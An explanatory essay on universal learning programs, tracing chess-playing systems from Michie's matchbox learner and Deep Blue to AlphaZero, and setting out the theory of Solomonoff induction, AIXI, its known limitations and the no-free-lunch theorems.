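# Universal learning programs and whether skills such as chess are specialisations of one general learner

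## What a universal learning program is, and four things the claim about chess can mean

A universal learning program is a single procedure that could learn any learnable task from experience. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing, and it has been accompanied by the claim that a skilled chess player or French translator, human or machine, is a general learner whose experience has all come from that one task. The opposing view is that skills need their own machinery, which an engineer or evolution has to build in.

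The claim about chess can mean at least four things. It may mean only that chess is an instance of the general learning problem, so an ideal learner would master it. It may mean that one learning algorithm, starting afresh on each task, can produce each skill. It may mean that a single trained system holds many skills at once, and that these draw on shared abilities. Or it may mean that general learners, in practice, play chess at least as well as programs designed for it. People often offer evidence for one of these meanings as if it were evidence for another, which causes much of the disagreement over universal learning.

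### Learners and skills

A *learner* is a procedure that turns experience (data, rewards) into a way of acting or predicting. A *skill* is the ability to do one kind of task well, whether that ability was learned or built in. The two are easy to confuse because people learn most of their skills, but a machine can have a skill without being a learner.

Michie (1963) described a machine made of matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and holds beads in several colours, one colour per square. A human operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays the square it indicates. If the game goes well, the operator adds to each box used an extra bead of the colour drawn from it, which makes the successful moves more likely next time. Michie wanted this effect to be strongest for the last moves of a game, so he put fewer beads of each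 colour in the late boxes, where an extra bead changes the odds more. The rule for adding beads is the learner, and the contents of the boxes after enough games are the skill, which would remain even if the operator forgot the rule.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, relied on hardly any learning. Its chips could detect about 8,000 chess features, such as a rook on an open file or a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). People created and tuned the large majority of these features and their weights by hand, and grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Engineers used one software tool to flag features for review when their exact weights seemed to make little difference, and another to discover that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low.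 A statistical summary of 700,000 grandmaster games also biased the machine towards moves that strong players had chosen. None of this could have taught Deep Blue a different game, because its move generator was an 8-by-8 array of logic circuits that represented a chessboard.

The program AlphaZero, by contrast, began with random moves and no chess knowledge except the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours through *self-play* (playing games against itself). So to judge whether a chess program is a general learner, one has to look at where its skill came from, because superb play alone is not evidence of one.

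### Universal, general-purpose and specialised

A *universal learner* is a learner meant to succeed on every computable task, given enough experience and computation. A task is computable if some computer program would do it correctly. The computation needed may well be more than anyone could ever carry out. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is universal in roughly this sense, and no real computer can run it exactly. A *general-purpose learner* is a practical learner that works on many different tasks, though not all, without redesign. The learning programs that have played good chess are general-purpose at best.

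Every successful learner also has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some explanations of its data over others. Data alone never determine what comes next. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6 and continue it differently, and a learner that predicts 8 does so because it favours simple rules. Michie's machine had an inductive bias because Michie used a single box for all positions that are rotations or reflections of one another, so what the machine learned about one corner of the board also applied to the other three. Michie built this fact about noughts and crosses into the machine, which therefore did not have to learn it. How much of this help a learner can have and still count as general is a matter of degree, and the question arises for nearly every chess program that learns.

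Finally, *specialisation* is what happens when a general learner gets its experience from one task. The learner's procedure stays the same, but what it learns becomes narrow. Deep Blue is not an example of specialisation in this sense, because its engineers designed it to be narrow.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning from rewards instead of from correct answers, as the matchboxes do. A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Players write chess games down as text ("e4 e5 Nf3"), so a language model can produce chess moves even if nobody built it for chess. *Fine-tuning* means training a network further, after its main training, on narrower material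 such as chess games alone.

*Minimax search*, the fifth, involves no learning at all. The program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. The value V of a position s is then

V(s) = the maximum of V over the positions reachable in one move, if it is the program's turn;
V(s) = the minimum of V over those positions, if it is the opponent's turn.

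A minimax search carried to the end of every possible game would give perfect chess. There are far too many games for that, so a program stops after some number of moves and applies an *evaluation function*, an estimate of who stands better. Deep Blue used a refined form of minimax, and its evaluation function had 8,000 features. Chess programs that learn have mostly tried to learn this function.

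### From the child machine to NeuroChess

Alan Turing had the main idea early. In a 1948 report he likened an infant's cortex to an unorganised machine that suitable training could organise, and in 1950 he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing one to imitate an adult's. He hoped that the child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because then the programming would be easy and most of the machine's abilities would come from teaching. He planned to use rewards and punishments, but thought them too slow on their own and wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well. He had tried to teach one such machine himself and did not consider the attempt a success.

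The first well-known program with "general" in its name was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began in 1957. It compared the present state of a problem with the desired one and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, described a core that dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators", and a separate "task environment" that held the particulars of a subject, such as "knowing about chess". The core took up some 4,700 words of computer memory and the environment for symbolic logic another 2,100. This design is very close to the idea of chess as a general program plus an attachment. But a programmer had to write each attachment, so GPS was a general solver but not much of a learner, and the version Newell described had complete environments only for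 logic and for a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The same group also wrote a chess program, which the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) lists separately from GPS.

Jacques Pitrat, a French researcher, published the first general game-playing program in 1968. Such a program receives the rules of a game as input and has to work out how to play. An annual competition, held since 2005, gives programs five or ten minutes to study the rules of an unfamiliar game and then one minute per move. IEEE Spectrum reported that the rules of chess can be written in four pages of a special description language, and that such programs were unlikely to compete with specialised ones at Go or poker. Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked in the same article whether the intelligence in a specialised program lies in the program or in the programmer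 who invented its recipe, which is a fair question about Deep Blue.

Learning from experience returned with Morph, a chess program that Robert Levinson and students built around 1990. Morph stored patterns of attack and defence, each with a weight between 0 and 1 estimating how good positions with that pattern were, and adjusted both patterns and weights after each game. It looked only one move ahead and started with very little chess knowledge, not even the values of the pieces. In *Morph II*, Levinson (1994) reported that the program could beat human novices and set out a plan for a successor, the "Universal Agent", that would treat chess as one case of a "Game of Abstract Mathematical Relations". Levinson acknowledged a weakness in the original program, which was that people had supplied its language of patterns and that language suited chess ideally. The successor was to derive its patterns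 from the rules of any game it received. Levinson also intended it to reach master strength at chess, a goal he thought "well within reach" but had not yet achieved.

Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, from the same year, shows in more detail where the difficulty lay. Thrun, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, trained a neural network to evaluate positions with a method called temporal-difference learning. The final position of a game gets the target value 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every earlier position sₜ gets a target from the network's own estimate two half-moves later (a half-move is one move by one player):

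target(sₜ) = γ · V(sₜ₊₂), with γ = 0.98.

The result therefore spreads backwards from the end of the game to the opening, weakening a little at each step. This rule is not specific to chess, and Gerald Tesauro had already used the same approach to build a program that played backgammon at grandmaster level. It was not enough for chess, because a network that learns purely from examples has to see many versions of a knight fork before it learns that the queen's position is relevant and the number of weak pawns is not. Thrun therefore described each board to the network using features that people had designed. He also added a second network, trained on 120,000 expert games, that predicted how a position would develop and so indicated which features mattered.

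Even with this help, NeuroChess won only about 13% of its games against GNU Chess, a freely available *chess engine* (a program built to play chess), when both used the same search. It had learned to protect its pieces and its king, but it played very poor openings, often bringing its queen out at once. Thrun traced the habit to the training data. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning, and the network learned to treat a central queen as an advantage in itself. More self-play corrected the habit but took much more training time.

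### Why chess, and how to read a rating

In 1950 Turing mentioned two ways machines might begin: with an abstract activity like chess, or by being given good sense organs and taught English. He thought both were worth trying. Chess attracted so much of the work for practical reasons, which Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991) set out for a conference panel in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*. The rules are simple to program, but the reasoning is hard. Experts are easy to find, and psychologists have studied them in detail. Most importantly, progress can be measured by a score. David Wilkins, one of the panellists, remarked that in natural language research it can be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improves on earlier work, whereas chess gives precise answers.

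Another panellist, Jonathan Schaeffer, objected that researchers could improve this score more by making a move generator 10% faster than by spending years on a program that learns. As a result, he said, most work on computer chess had become "engineering, not science". His objection matters for the claim about universal learning because a test that rewards only playing strength cannot distinguish a program that learns from one that is just very well engineered.

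Playing strength is usually given as an *Elo rating*, after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. For a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. If NeuroChess lost every game it didn't win, its score against GNU Chess was 13%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 330 points. If some of those games were draws, the deficit was smaller.

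The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in a pool of players would change no prediction. Each pool sets its own overall level by convention. A rating of 2200 from a national federation, 2200 on a chess website and 2200 on a list of engines that play only each other are three different measurements, and nobody can compare them without games between the pools. Claims that a program plays "at master level" often rest on comparing ratings from different pools without such games.

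### The four readings

The *reduction reading* holds that chess can be written as an instance of the general learning problem, so an ideal learner would master it. Supporting this reading requires a definition of the general problem, a demonstration that chess fits it, and a proof that the ideal learner succeeds on problems of that sort. A gap in the proof would count against it, for instance if the guarantee left out some condition that learning chess requires. Tournament results are irrelevant. It is easy to show that chess fits. Levinson described any such game by its objects, the relations among them that stay fixed (the layout of the board) or change (which piece is on which square), the permitted operations, and the starting and ending conditions, and chess can be described this way. The step from fitting to mastery matters more, since a general description of chess does not by itself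 make anything good at the game. The reduction reading can be true while every existing general learner plays badly, which was roughly the situation in 1994.

On the *one-algorithm reading*, the same learning algorithm produces each skill when trained separately on each task. Experiments can test this reading. The best evidence would be one algorithm, with the same settings, becoming strong at chess and at tasks very different from chess. The evidence weakens as the tasks become more alike or as people build in more knowledge about each one. An algorithm that works at chess only after somebody has designed chess features for it, as with NeuroChess, is evidence against this reading. AlphaZero is much better evidence for it, since it used one algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although three board games are a small part of what there is to learn.

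AlphaZero is also the clearest case where this reading is true and the next one is false. It trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Similarly, Michie's bead rule could train a second set of boxes for another small game, but the boxes trained for noughts and crosses would be useless for that game.

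The *one-system reading* requires not only a shared method but a single trained system whose many skills draw on shared abilities. A program that passed every chess position to the engine Stockfish and every other question to a language model would play excellent chess and write passable letters, but it would not qualify, because the two skills would have nothing in common. The relevant evidence is *transfer*, the effect of learning one task on performance in another. If practice at chess improves other reasoning, or if general training makes chess quicker to learn, that supports the reading. If chess skill can be gained or lost without affecting other skills, that counts against it. The system need not outplay a chess engine. Even the best human players can't, yet people are single systems with many skills, some of which surely share memory and attention.

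The last reading, the *performance reading*, is that general learners match or beat systems designed for one task. Matches between the two kinds of system settle whether this is true, provided both sides have comparable hardware and time and no parts made for chess have been added to the general learner. Unlike a theorem, the answer can change from one year to the next. It also doesn't depend on whether one system can do everything. AlphaZero beat a world-champion program in each of its three games, using a separately trained network for each.

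A public argument in December 2025 shows how easily these readings are confused. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had called the idea of general intelligence nonsense. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* recounts, he cited chess, which humans play terribly compared with machines, as a sign of how limited human intelligence is. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that a general system is one whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains come close to this. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Human losses to chess engines are evidence about performance, so they do not count against Hassabis's claim about what a learner could do in principle, which is closest to the reduction reading.

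## Chess as a special case of an ideal learner

Hassabis's claim about what a learner could do in principle has an exact counterpart in mathematics. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a method of prediction that works for every computable source of data. In 2000 Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also acts and receives rewards. Chess is one of the computable environments AIXI could face, so if AIXI masters all of them, it masters chess, and the reduction reading is true. Hutter proved some steps of this argument and gave only informal reasons for others. Later work, some of it his own, showed that the general claim fails without further assumptions.

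### Simplicity as program length

The theory needs a measure of how simple an explanation is. *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a very short program prints it. Most strings have no such program, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits.

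The choice of computer makes little difference to K, because a program that translates one universal computer's language into another's has a fixed length, so switching computers changes K by at most a constant. A more serious problem is that no program can compute K. One can run more and more programs and record the shortest that has printed x so far, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter one that is still running will eventually print x.

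K also ignores running time, which matters a great deal for chess. The description of the rules used in general game playing is four pages long, or about 100,000 bits at 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character. The minimax rule adds only a few more lines, however long the resulting program would take to finish. A perfect opponent is therefore quite simple in Kolmogorov's sense, and probably simpler than a grandmaster, because a full description of a grandmaster would also have to specify the grandmaster's mistakes.

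### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose someone feeds the computer U a series of coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of l bits is 2^(−l). The chance that the output begins with x is therefore

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is Solomonoff's *prior*, the probability he assigns to x before seeing any data. To predict, one discards the programs that contradict the data so far and combines the predictions of all the rest, giving more weight to simpler programs. If the only programs left are a 10-bit program that continues the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8 and a 15-bit program that continues it with some other number, the first has 32 times the weight of the second, so 8 gets a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

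We can prove that this works, starting with the case of a source that produces one fixed computable sequence. Let q_t be the probability the method gave to the symbol that appeared at step t. The squared shortfall (1 − q_t)² is at most −½ ln q_t. Summed over all steps, this bound is −½ times the logarithm of the product of all the q_t, which is the prior probability of the whole sequence. That probability is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program for the sequence contributes that much alone. The total squared shortfall is therefore at most (ln 2 / 2)·K.

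Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sources that involve chance. If the bits come from a computable probability distribution μ, then

Σ_t E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + a constant,

where ξ_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the method and the true source give to the next bit being 0, and E is the average over the sequences the source might produce. For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the first term on the right is about 347. Leaving the constant aside, the method's probability can be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 occasions on average, since each one adds at least 0.01 to the total. The sequence may go on for ever and this limit will not grow. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concluded that, if one ignores the cost of computing, the problem of sequence prediction has been solved in a universal way. That seems right, at least for sources that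 are computable.

### From prediction to action

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but a chess move changes what happens next. AIXI therefore has to predict the consequences of actions it might take. At each step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Its rule for choosing the action at step t, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give in one line, is

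a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- q is a program that could be the environment. The last sum covers every q that, given the actions a_1 to a_{t+m}, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 to o_{t+m} r_{t+m}. These include the ones the agent has already received, so any program that contradicts its past drops out.
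- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of that program, as in Solomonoff's prior.
- [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] is the total reward in one possible future, and m is how many steps beyond the present one the agent looks ahead.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible responses of the environment, and each max picks the agent's best action at that point. "Arg max" means that the result is the best action itself and not its value.

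The alternation of max and Σ closely resembles minimax, except that a weighted average over possible responses replaces the opponent's best reply. Hutter uses chess to explain why looking ahead is essential here. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, even if it received rewards for capturing pieces.

### A board game as an environment

In Hutter's treatment of two-player games, the agent is one player and the environment is both the other player and the referee. The agent's moves y_1, y_2, … are its actions and the opponent's moves o_1, o_2, … are its observations. All rewards are zero until the game ends after n rounds. The agent then receives V, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Dummy moves extend shorter games to n rounds.

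Suppose for now that the agent knows its environment completely, including the fact that the opponent plays perfectly. The opponent's reply to any move is then certain, and each sum over responses has only one term that counts. In the last round, the agent chooses y_n knowing that the reply will be whichever o_n makes V smallest, so the position is worth the maximum over y_n of the minimum over o_n. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first move:

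y_1 = arg max_{y_1} min_{o_1} … max_{y_n} min_{o_n} V(y_1 o_1 … y_n o_n)

An agent that knows the game and faces a perfect opponent chooses its moves by minimax, so it plays perfect chess if it looks ahead to the end of the game. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which first stated the theory, gave the formal proof.

A much smaller game shows the calculation in full. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The agent moves first.

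If the agent takes one stone, three are left. Whether the opponent then takes one or two, the agent takes the rest and wins. Both replies are worth +1 to the agent, so the minimum is +1.

If the agent takes two stones, two are left. The opponent can take both and win, which is worth −1 to the agent, or take one and leave the last for the agent, which is worth +1. The minimum of these two values is −1.

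The value of the game is max(+1, −1) = +1, and the agent takes one stone.

The result holds only if the opponent plays perfectly. Starting from three stones, minimax rates both moves as losing, so it gives no reason to prefer either. But if the agent knows that its opponent always takes one stone, it should also take one, because the opponent will then take one of the remaining two and leave the agent the last. AIXI's rule selects this move because it averages over what the opponent will actually do. Hutter rightly regards this ability to exploit a weak opponent as an advantage over ordinary minimax.

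### When the agent does not know the game

So far the agent has been given the rules and the opponent's strategy. AIXI is given neither, so it replaces the known environment with a mixture of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. In the stones game, suppose only two programs are left, both containing a perfect opponent. Whoever takes the last stone wins in the first program, which is 12 bits long, and loses in the second, which is 13 bits long. The extra bit halves the second program's weight, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

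Taking one of the four stones wins under the first rule and loses under the second, so its expected reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Taking two loses under both rules, so its expected reward is −1. The agent takes one, and by the end of the game it can tell from the reward which program is wrong. From then on it plays as if it knew the rule. The real mixture contains infinitely many programs, some very strange, but the agent is supposed to learn in the same way.

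Hutter expects AIXI to learn chess in stages. At first it makes many illegal moves and loses every game. If an illegal move immediately loses the game, it soon learns which moves are legal. Next it learns which positions are lost, then which positions lead to those, so it tries to delay losing for as long as possible. Surviving for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master is already an achievement. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent brings a reward. Once it has the complete rules, it immediately works out that minimax is the best strategy and beats all grandmasters. This task is harder than that of self-play programs such as AlphaZero, because they start with the rules.

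This account is plausible, but Hutter says that the discussion is informal and that quantitative results are hard to obtain. The theory's central claim is also informal. He labels it a claim and words it as an expectation: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal."

AIXI's predictions provably converge to the truth for the actions it takes. If it always opens with the king's pawn, the theorem guarantees that it will learn what happens after that move, but not what would happen after moving the queen's pawn, which might be better. Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

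A stronger theorem exists for agents that consider fewer environments. It applies to a class of environments if some single policy (a rule for choosing actions) eventually earns the best possible average reward in every environment in the class. Hutter reports that an agent using a weighted mixture of just that class will then do so too, and he lists repeated games as one such class. An agent that assumes its world is a series of separate games can therefore provably learn to play as well as possible in the long run, though it still has to discover which game it is playing. That assumption gives the agent a lot of information about its world, and the theorem does not cover AIXI, which starts without it. For chess, the reduction reading is therefore proved for a learner that is somewhat less than universal.

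Learning could still be slow, because the result of a chess game carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Hutter suggests that a teacher could also reward single moves, counting roughly half of them as good to give the most information. Or the teacher could show example games as pairs of a position and a sensible move. He argues, again informally, that the agent would learn the pattern from the examples alone and would need rewards only to find out that it is meant to continue the pattern.

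### The price in computation

No computer can run AIXI because its sum over programs, like K, depends on which programs will ever produce the required output, and nobody can tell that in general. Hutter therefore defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. Each program must propose an action and estimate the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to some length and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. At every move it runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within those limits that has such a proof.

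The time per move is of order t·2^l. Even with l = 100 (about twelve typed characters) and t = 1, this is about 10^30 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need some 40,000 years for one move, after an even longer search for proofs. A program that plays brilliantly but cannot prove that its moves are good also gets no credit for them. AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a game, and Hutter mentions that chess players usually find it hard to take over a game that someone else has begun.

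Veness and colleagues defend AIXI as a principle rather than an algorithm. They argue that it defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited, much as minimax does in decision theory, and so can guide the design of practical programs. This defence is reasonable for the theory as a whole but less convincing for chess, which is hard mainly because of the computation it requires. Hutter himself observes that with unlimited computing power perfect chess would be trivial, whereas driving a car would not, since nobody has even defined that problem precisely. He also discusses another search problem, finding the shortest route through a set of towns, and writes that reducing it to AIXI is "simply an overkill". The same is true of chess if someone has already written down the rules. AIXI goes beyond exhaustive search by describing how to learn the rules, and how the opponent plays, from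 experience.

### Traps, complex predictors and bad machines

Even with unlimited computation, a universal agent can't do well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, and action 0 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent chooses first, it will get nothing in one of the two environments, and it has no way of knowing beforehand which one it is in.

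This is not a fault of AIXI in particular, and Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of the reward lost through them. By that measure, an agent that goes to hell has made only one mistake. Chess played as a series of games has no such traps, because a new game begins after every loss. But the example rules out the strongest form of the universal claim, that one agent could come close to the best possible reward in every computable environment.

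Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no simple program that a computer can run is nearly as general as Solomonoff's method. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts, so that the predictor is wrong at every step. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg extends this result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict their rewards. He also shows that beyond a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a given predictor can learn all sequences up to that complexity, even when it can.

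Another result in the same paper answers much of this apparent objection to one short learning procedure behind every skill. Legg describes a simple predictor that, after seeing n symbols, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits the data. It eventually predicts every sequence for which, once n is large enough, some program can produce the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps. Therefore, only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require complex predictors. A perfect chess opponent is not in that category, because its time per move, though enormous, has a fixed upper limit, while the number of steps Legg's predictor allows doubles with every symbol.

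The most damaging results for AIXI came from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI's Pareto optimality had been one of the main theorems in its favour. For policy B to improve on policy A, the two must choose different actions at some point. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes A's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. B does worse than A there, so B is not an improvement in every environment. A policy of resigning every chess game on the first move is therefore Pareto optimal too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the proof to policies that choose at random.

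Pareto optimality does not guarantee good results in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that agents with substantial prior knowledge about Earth would do better there than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Similarly, AIXI would lose its first games of chess to a modest program that already knows the rules.

Leike and Hutter also showed that the choice of universal computer can make an agent act very badly, although it hardly matters for prediction. For example, a poor chess policy might always begin by advancing a rook's pawn and win one game in ten. There is a universal computer whose short programs make AIXI almost certain that any departure from this policy will lead to zero reward for ever. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as the expected reward stays above some tiny threshold ε. Experience never corrects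 the belief, because AIXI never departs from the policy and so never sees where the imagined world differs from the real one. On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter agree that computers of this kind should count as unnatural, but nobody has managed to say exactly what a natural one is. One proposal is to allow only computers with short translation programs to and from some standard machine. This does not help much, because the choice of standard machine is just as arbitrary. The bad computers can also be fairly close to a good one. With ε = 1/1000, ten extra bits are enough to run the good computer's programs on the bad one, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the bad policy is simple.

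Adding exploration is a better remedy. AIXI gets stuck because it has too little reason to try actions that look bad. A modified agent called BayesExp, which explores deliberately, approaches the best possible average reward whichever computer one chooses. This is dangerous in the world at large, because the agent will take actions it predicts are likely to be disastrous, but in chess it only loses some games. Leike and Hutter's results therefore seem a much more serious problem for AIXI as a theory of intelligence in general than for the claim that a suitably modified ideal learner would master chess.

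Some critics reject the preference for simple environments altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers across a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to give simple ones more weight. Lattimore and Hutter have defended the razor by showing that some learners do better than others on average when simpler problems count for more, though this does not prove that simpler problems are more likely in the real world.

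### Attempts to approximate the ideal

The oldest practical method related to these ideas is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. The method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l a share of the time proportional to 2^(−l). If some program of l bits finds a solution in t steps, the whole search takes about 2^l·t steps, so with a 20-bit program the search takes roughly a million times as long as running that program alone. Levin search is of little use for choosing chess moves, because there is no quick way to check that a move is the best one.

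Veness and colleagues produced the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could run. They simplified both halves of the rule to reduce the computation needed. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a limited number of possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than examining them all. In the experiments it sampled 500 futures per decision while learning. The agent also mixes a family of much simpler models instead of all programs. These models predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and as in AIXI, simpler ones get more weight.

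They tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In noughts and crosses it received 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss and −3 for trying to play on an occupied square, so it had to learn from penalties which moves were legal, as in Hutter's story about chess. Its opponent moved at random. In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, its opponent played a theoretically perfect strategy, against which the best possible average reward is 1/18 per round. The other problems included mazes, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent did as well as or better than two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they were compared.

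These results show that the theory can lead to a working learner that handles quite different tasks. However, the experimenters set its memory length and how far it looked ahead separately for each problem. They also had to make it explore at random during learning, because it could not look far enough ahead to account for the benefit of gathering information.

A noughts-and-crosses board has 3^9 = 19,683 possible arrangements of symbols, legal or not. A chessboard has about 10^71, because each of its 64 squares has 13 possibilities (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing). Writing down one chessboard takes about 237 bits, but the agent's predictions in these tests used at most the last 96 bits, so with those settings it could not have taken the whole current position into account.

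In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to do the predicting. They ran randomly generated programs on a universal computer for a limited time and trained the networks to predict the next symbol of the output. Since short programs turn up more often than long ones, a network that predicts this output as well as possible has to give possible explanations roughly the same weights as Solomonoff's prior does. The largest networks did best, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. Most of the computation that Solomonoff's method would need at every prediction happens during training instead. The networks approximate only the predicting half of AIXI, though, so a chess player would still need a way to choose moves.

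## No-free-lunch theorems and what they rule out

The methods in the last section all give simple explanations more weight than complicated ones. *No-free-lunch theorems* show how much depends on this preference. They prove, in several versions, that no learner or search method beats all others across every possible problem. Most of them are evidence against general learners only if real tasks resemble a random sample of all possible tasks. People still often cite them as evidence that general learners cannot exist and that engineers have to design a method for each kind of task. On that view, a program that learns chess well owes its success to what its designers knew about chess.

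### Five examples and three unseen cases

Suppose that in a certain kind of chess endgame, whether White wins depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether White is a pawn ahead, whether White's king is the more active one, and whether it is White's turn. The answers can combine in eight ways. A learner has seen the result for five combinations and has to predict it for the other three.

Each unseen combination could have either label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the table, and the theorem treats all eight as equally likely. Whatever three predictions the learner makes, one completion agrees with all of them, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average number of correct predictions is

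(1·3 + 3·2 + 3·1 + 1·0) / 8 = 1.5,

which is exactly 50% of three. The five examples make no difference, because all eight completions are consistent with them. If White won every example with an extra pawn, a learner that expects this to continue does no better on average than one that bets against it, and neither does better than a coin.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general version. If there are k possible labels and every labelling is equally likely, then every learner's expected error rate on unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, whatever examples it was trained on. This is because each label for an unseen input still has probability 1/k after training.

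The theorem concerns only unseen cases. Over the whole table, a learner that remembers its five examples gets 6.5 of the eight labels right on average, or 81%, while one that ignores them gets 50%. So memory is useful even if all tables are equally likely, but no learner can generalise to the three unseen cases better than chance on average.

### Search methods, and a bad task for every learner

Wolpert and Macready published a similar theorem about search in 1997, and they restate it in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* before showing where it stops applying. A search method tries points one at a time, measures how good each one is, and uses the results to choose the next. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to the points, any two methods find equally good values after trying the same number of different points. With three points, each worth 0 or 1, there are eight assignments,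 and any method that tries two points finds at least one point worth 1 in six of them. How it picks the second point makes no difference, because the first value gives no information about the others. Moving towards better values is therefore no better on average than moving towards worse ones.

This result does not account for running time or memory, does not count repeated visits to the same point, and applies only to measures of success that depend on the values the search has found. The last condition matters for chess because self-play does not meet it.

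A third version, from learning theory, involves no average. For every learner there is a task on which it fails and some other learner succeeds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes it from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who offer it as a reason why no universal learner exists. The endgame table shows why the result is true. We can choose any five labels, let the learner make its three predictions, and complete the table with the opposite of each, so that the learner is wrong on all three. Another learner, which gives the answers in this table whatever examples it sees, makes no mistakes.

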